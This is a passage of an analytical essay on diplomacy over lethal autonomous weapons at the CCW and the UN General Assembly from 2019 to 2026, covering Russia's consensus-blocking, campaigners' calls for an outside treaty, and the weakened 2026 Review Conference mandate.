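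Extra time alone would not have solved this. Gjorgjinski's informal sessions made up for the three missing days, and the text still shrank at the end. But those days were of limited use because the state most likely to object was absent.

The critics mostly blamed the consensus rule and the states that exploited it, above all Russia. Sessions had also run late before Gjorgjinski became chair. Under Gill in 2018, the group approved its report at 1.15 a.m. on an unofficial sixth day, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*. Acheson presented Gjorgjinski's informal meetings as an attempt to recover time Russia had taken away. In August 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) welcomed his proposal for more meeting days.

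The Campaign did criticize how his draft would use those days. In a statement that Human Rights Watch (2019) published on 15 August, it objected that the proposed mandate would "lock in" two more years "of CCW talk but not action". This objection is consistent with its wish for more days each year, because it wanted them for negotiating a treaty, while the draft offered them for further discussion.

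Acheson's account of 25 March comes closest to blaming Gjorgjinski for giving way on procedure, because he shortened the discussion of human control even though several delegations had defended his programme. He could not easily have refused, since the group could not start work without a programme and Russia could have kept objecting while the five-day session ran out.

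## Why did some want a treaty made outside the CCW, and what came of it?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cared more about getting a treaty than about where states made it. During 2019 it went from warning that it might give up on the CCW to urging governments to act elsewhere. Seven years later, states had not begun negotiating a treaty in any forum, but the UN General Assembly had taken up autonomous weapons, and CCW states had agreed to draft an "instrument" without settling whether it would be binding.

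### How the demand hardened

On 25 March, the day Gjorgjinski opened his first session, Wareham (2019) wrote in *Time to get serious before it's too late*, "We're not leaving the CCW, yet." She expected it to be obvious by November that the CCW had to start negotiating. If it did not, states "must pursue another path". In June the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned Gjorgjinski that willing states would do so. On 15 August it told him that it doubted the CCW could launch negotiations and was "looking closely at the UN General Assembly and other avenues".

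The annual meeting that November agreed only to two more years of talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then urged all nations to find ways to deal with the weapons "outside of the CCW in Geneva". The one government initiative it mentioned was a symposium, well short of a treaty conference, that Brazil planned to hold in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Ringing the Alarm on Killer Robots* (2019), published five days after the meeting, called for negotiations on a ban but did not say where to hold them.

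By September 2020 the Campaign had moved its deadline to the Review Conference of December 2021. It had little choice, because a coalition of NGOs cannot convene a treaty conference. A government has to host one or propose it at the UN, and Wareham had acknowledged in August 2019 that the governments at the talks kept insisting that the CCW was the right place.

Article 36 wrote mostly about the content of the rules in its 2019 and 2020 papers, but in May 2021 it took a clear position on where they should be negotiated. Its *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* said that the coming Review Conference had to move directly to negotiations "or states need to begin that process independently". It cited a UN panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020, which described drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. The report did not make clear whether the drones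 had chosen their own targets there.

The ICRC was open to work outside the CCW, but it never joined the call to abandon the Geneva talks. After the expert group's last session of 2022, the ICRC asked states in *Autonomous weapons* (2022) to take "immediate, concrete steps at the international level" towards treaty negotiations. The following year it welcomed several initiatives outside the CCW, including a communiqué in which 32 Latin American and Caribbean states promoted urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. By 2026 it was asking states to negotiate in Geneva.

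### The two routes

Campaigners wanted a treaty made elsewhere mainly because of the CCW's consensus rule, but they also thought the CCW treated the subject too narrowly. In August 2019 Wareham complained that the talks had become "more technical and less values-based" since states set up the expert group. She said they put military and national security concerns ahead of ethics and human rights. Talks in another forum could return to ethics and human rights, and could include states that had never joined the CCW.

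Shortly before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) named an independent process and the General Assembly as alternatives to the CCW. It developed both options in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. In announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2022) gave the landmine and cluster munition treaties as precedents for an independent process and the nuclear weapons ban treaty as a precedent for going through the General Assembly.

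In an independent process, a government offers to host negotiations and invites states that share its aim. The participants write their own rules, which can include voting. Canada led such a process for the 1997 landmine treaty, and Norway led one for the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Both governments acted after CCW talks on the same weapons had achieved less than they wanted.

The General Assembly route starts when UN members vote to convene a conference. Opponents can attend and argue, but they cannot stop the others from adopting a text. The Assembly voted in 2016 to hold negotiations on a nuclear ban, and 122 states adopted the treaty in July 2017. None of the states with nuclear weapons took part.

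Human Rights Watch identified four features that had helped such processes produce strong treaties quickly: a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear and ambitious deadlines, and a commitment to inclusivity. A common purpose and inclusivity can conflict, because a conference open to every state will include some that reject its purpose. An independent process avoids this only by starting with states that have already accepted the aim.

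Neither route can bind a state that refuses to join the resulting treaty. The same is true of a CCW protocol, because each party to the convention decides separately which protocols to accept. Russia and the United States could therefore allow a text to be adopted by consensus in Geneva and still decline to be bound by it.

### "Militarily significant states"

The main objection to a treaty without the major powers was that it would change little. On 27 March 2019, as more delegations spoke in favour of new law, Finland quoted the CCW's preamble on the importance of "militarily significant states" taking part. The United Kingdom said that a new legal instrument "would not have any practical effect". The Netherlands warned that a hurried agreement could "weaken or hollow out existing humanitarian protections".

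Acheson (2019) reported these remarks in the editorial *Will the "insignificant states" please stand up* and strongly disagreed with them. Acheson wrote that nuclear-armed states and their allies had used the same argument for decades to decide what counted as realistic. They had dismissed the governments that wanted a nuclear ban as "radical dreamers", but those governments made the treaty anyway. States that opposed the bans on landmines and cluster bombs had also claimed that existing law was sufficient.

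Brazil's delegation replied that a new instrument would not harm states that already followed international law, unless the world had moved to one where "might makes right". This answers the Dutch warning better than it answers the British objection, because if every state already complied, a treaty would be harmless but might also be unnecessary. The nuclear precedent is also limited. Smaller states wrote that treaty over the objections of larger ones, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons because of it.

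The campaigners had a better answer: a treaty can affect states that never sign it. In August 2019 Wareham argued that binding rules would "stigmatize problematic weapons technology" and influence both armed groups and states outside the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2022) told the CCW's annual meeting in November 2022 that stigma would also help prevent arms races and proliferation. It warned that every year of delay gave developers more time to make the weapons commercially viable.

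At least one opponent, the United States, took this possibility seriously. Acheson reported that it was worried about the "stigmatisation of technology", which would make little sense if a treaty could influence only its members. But stigma may be harder to create for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines, because a mine is easy to recognise, while two drones can look identical even if only one selects its own targets.

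Stigma can also weaken when states feel threatened. Al-Monitor (2026) mentioned recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty, which governments justified by citing the threat from Russia. Finland, which had raised the objection about militarily significant states in 2019, was among those that left. The withdrawals support Finland's narrower point that states find it harder to give up a weapon when a dangerous neighbour keeps it, but they do not show that the treaty failed, since most of its members stayed.

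### From the 2021 conference to the General Assembly

The Campaign's second deadline was December 2021. According to UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*, the expert group finished its report on 8 December without recommending a mandate for future work, and left the decision to the Review Conference the following week. New Zealand had recently joined 66 other countries in calling for a binding instrument. UNA-UK, which ran the Campaign's British branch, wrote that if the conference failed, these states would have to consider negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as was done for landmines and cluster munitions.

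The conference did not start negotiations, and the expert group returned to Geneva in 2022. No government opened an independent treaty process. In *An Agenda for Action*, published that November, Human Rights Watch described "close to 10 years of talk with no tangible results" and wrote that the "vast majority" of CCW parties agreed on the urgent need for a treaty. That looks too strong, because UNA-UK's figure eleven months earlier was 67 countries, only about half the convention's membership, although more may have joined them in between.

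In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked world leaders to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026, as reported in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Austria and 43 co-sponsors then put a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly. The ICRC reported that 164 states supported it, which was the total from the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

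Far more states supported the resolution than were calling for a treaty, partly because the resolution was much less demanding. It stressed the urgent need to address the challenges these weapons raised but did not open negotiations, so a state could vote for it and still believe that existing law was enough. The 164 votes are therefore good evidence that states wanted the UN to deal with the subject, but weaker evidence that they would have voted to convene a treaty conference.

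Guterres reported in 2024 on the views of states and others, and again called for a treaty by 2026. In another resolution, 79/62, the Assembly arranged informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a briefing by the Campaign under its newer name, Stop Killer Robots, encouraged every state to attend and explained that the meeting would concentrate on subjects that had received less attention in Geneva, such as human rights, ethics and security. The consultations addressed the complaint about the CCW's narrow agenda but did nothing about the consensus rule, because the states attending were not there to adopt a treaty.

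### Back to Geneva

Meanwhile, at their annual meeting in November 2023, the CCW's parties gave the expert group a more specific task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired this work from 2024. His draft used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combined the two terms that states had argued over in 2019. In March 2026 he expected states to miss Guterres's deadline, since they were struggling to agree even on non-binding elements.

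The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript published by the UN. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought the report understated the group's progress but was still "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations", and called the Review Conference in November the "decisive moment".

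By then the campaigners had put their hopes in the CCW again. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. A similar share of the parties had backed group calls for a treaty in 2020, but now the states had committed themselves to a particular draft.

In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new CCW protocol, and to reaffirm the urgency of doing so through a General Assembly resolution. It treated the General Assembly as a way to put pressure on the CCW talks, not as a replacement for them. In a joint statement that August, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, Guterres and Spoljaric said the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

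### The Seventh Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the conference that states launch negotiations. On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, used reports by Politico and NPR to describe the talks that followed. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

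*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said in the corridors. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The wording then weakened in stages.

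| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
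| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The states that wanted a treaty made most of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

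States announced the agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts will do the work and report back that year.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already deploying autonomous technology. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Nine days earlier, Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to take decisive action would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". It had asked in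 September for a mandate to negotiate new law, which the conference did not provide.

Others renewed the call to leave the CCW. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, had co-sponsored a forum in New York in September at which ministers and UN officials asked states to begin negotiations at the Review Conference. After the conference, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, implored frustrated states in its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere.

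Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, defended the outcome as a "significant achievement", while admitting that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Her defence has some merit, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, whereas the new one covers the instrument itself and has a date. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later.

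But the Assembly had specified a convention from the start, and its members could vote. The CCW's parties specified only an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. Russia and the United States can each prevent it from becoming binding, as they could in 2019.
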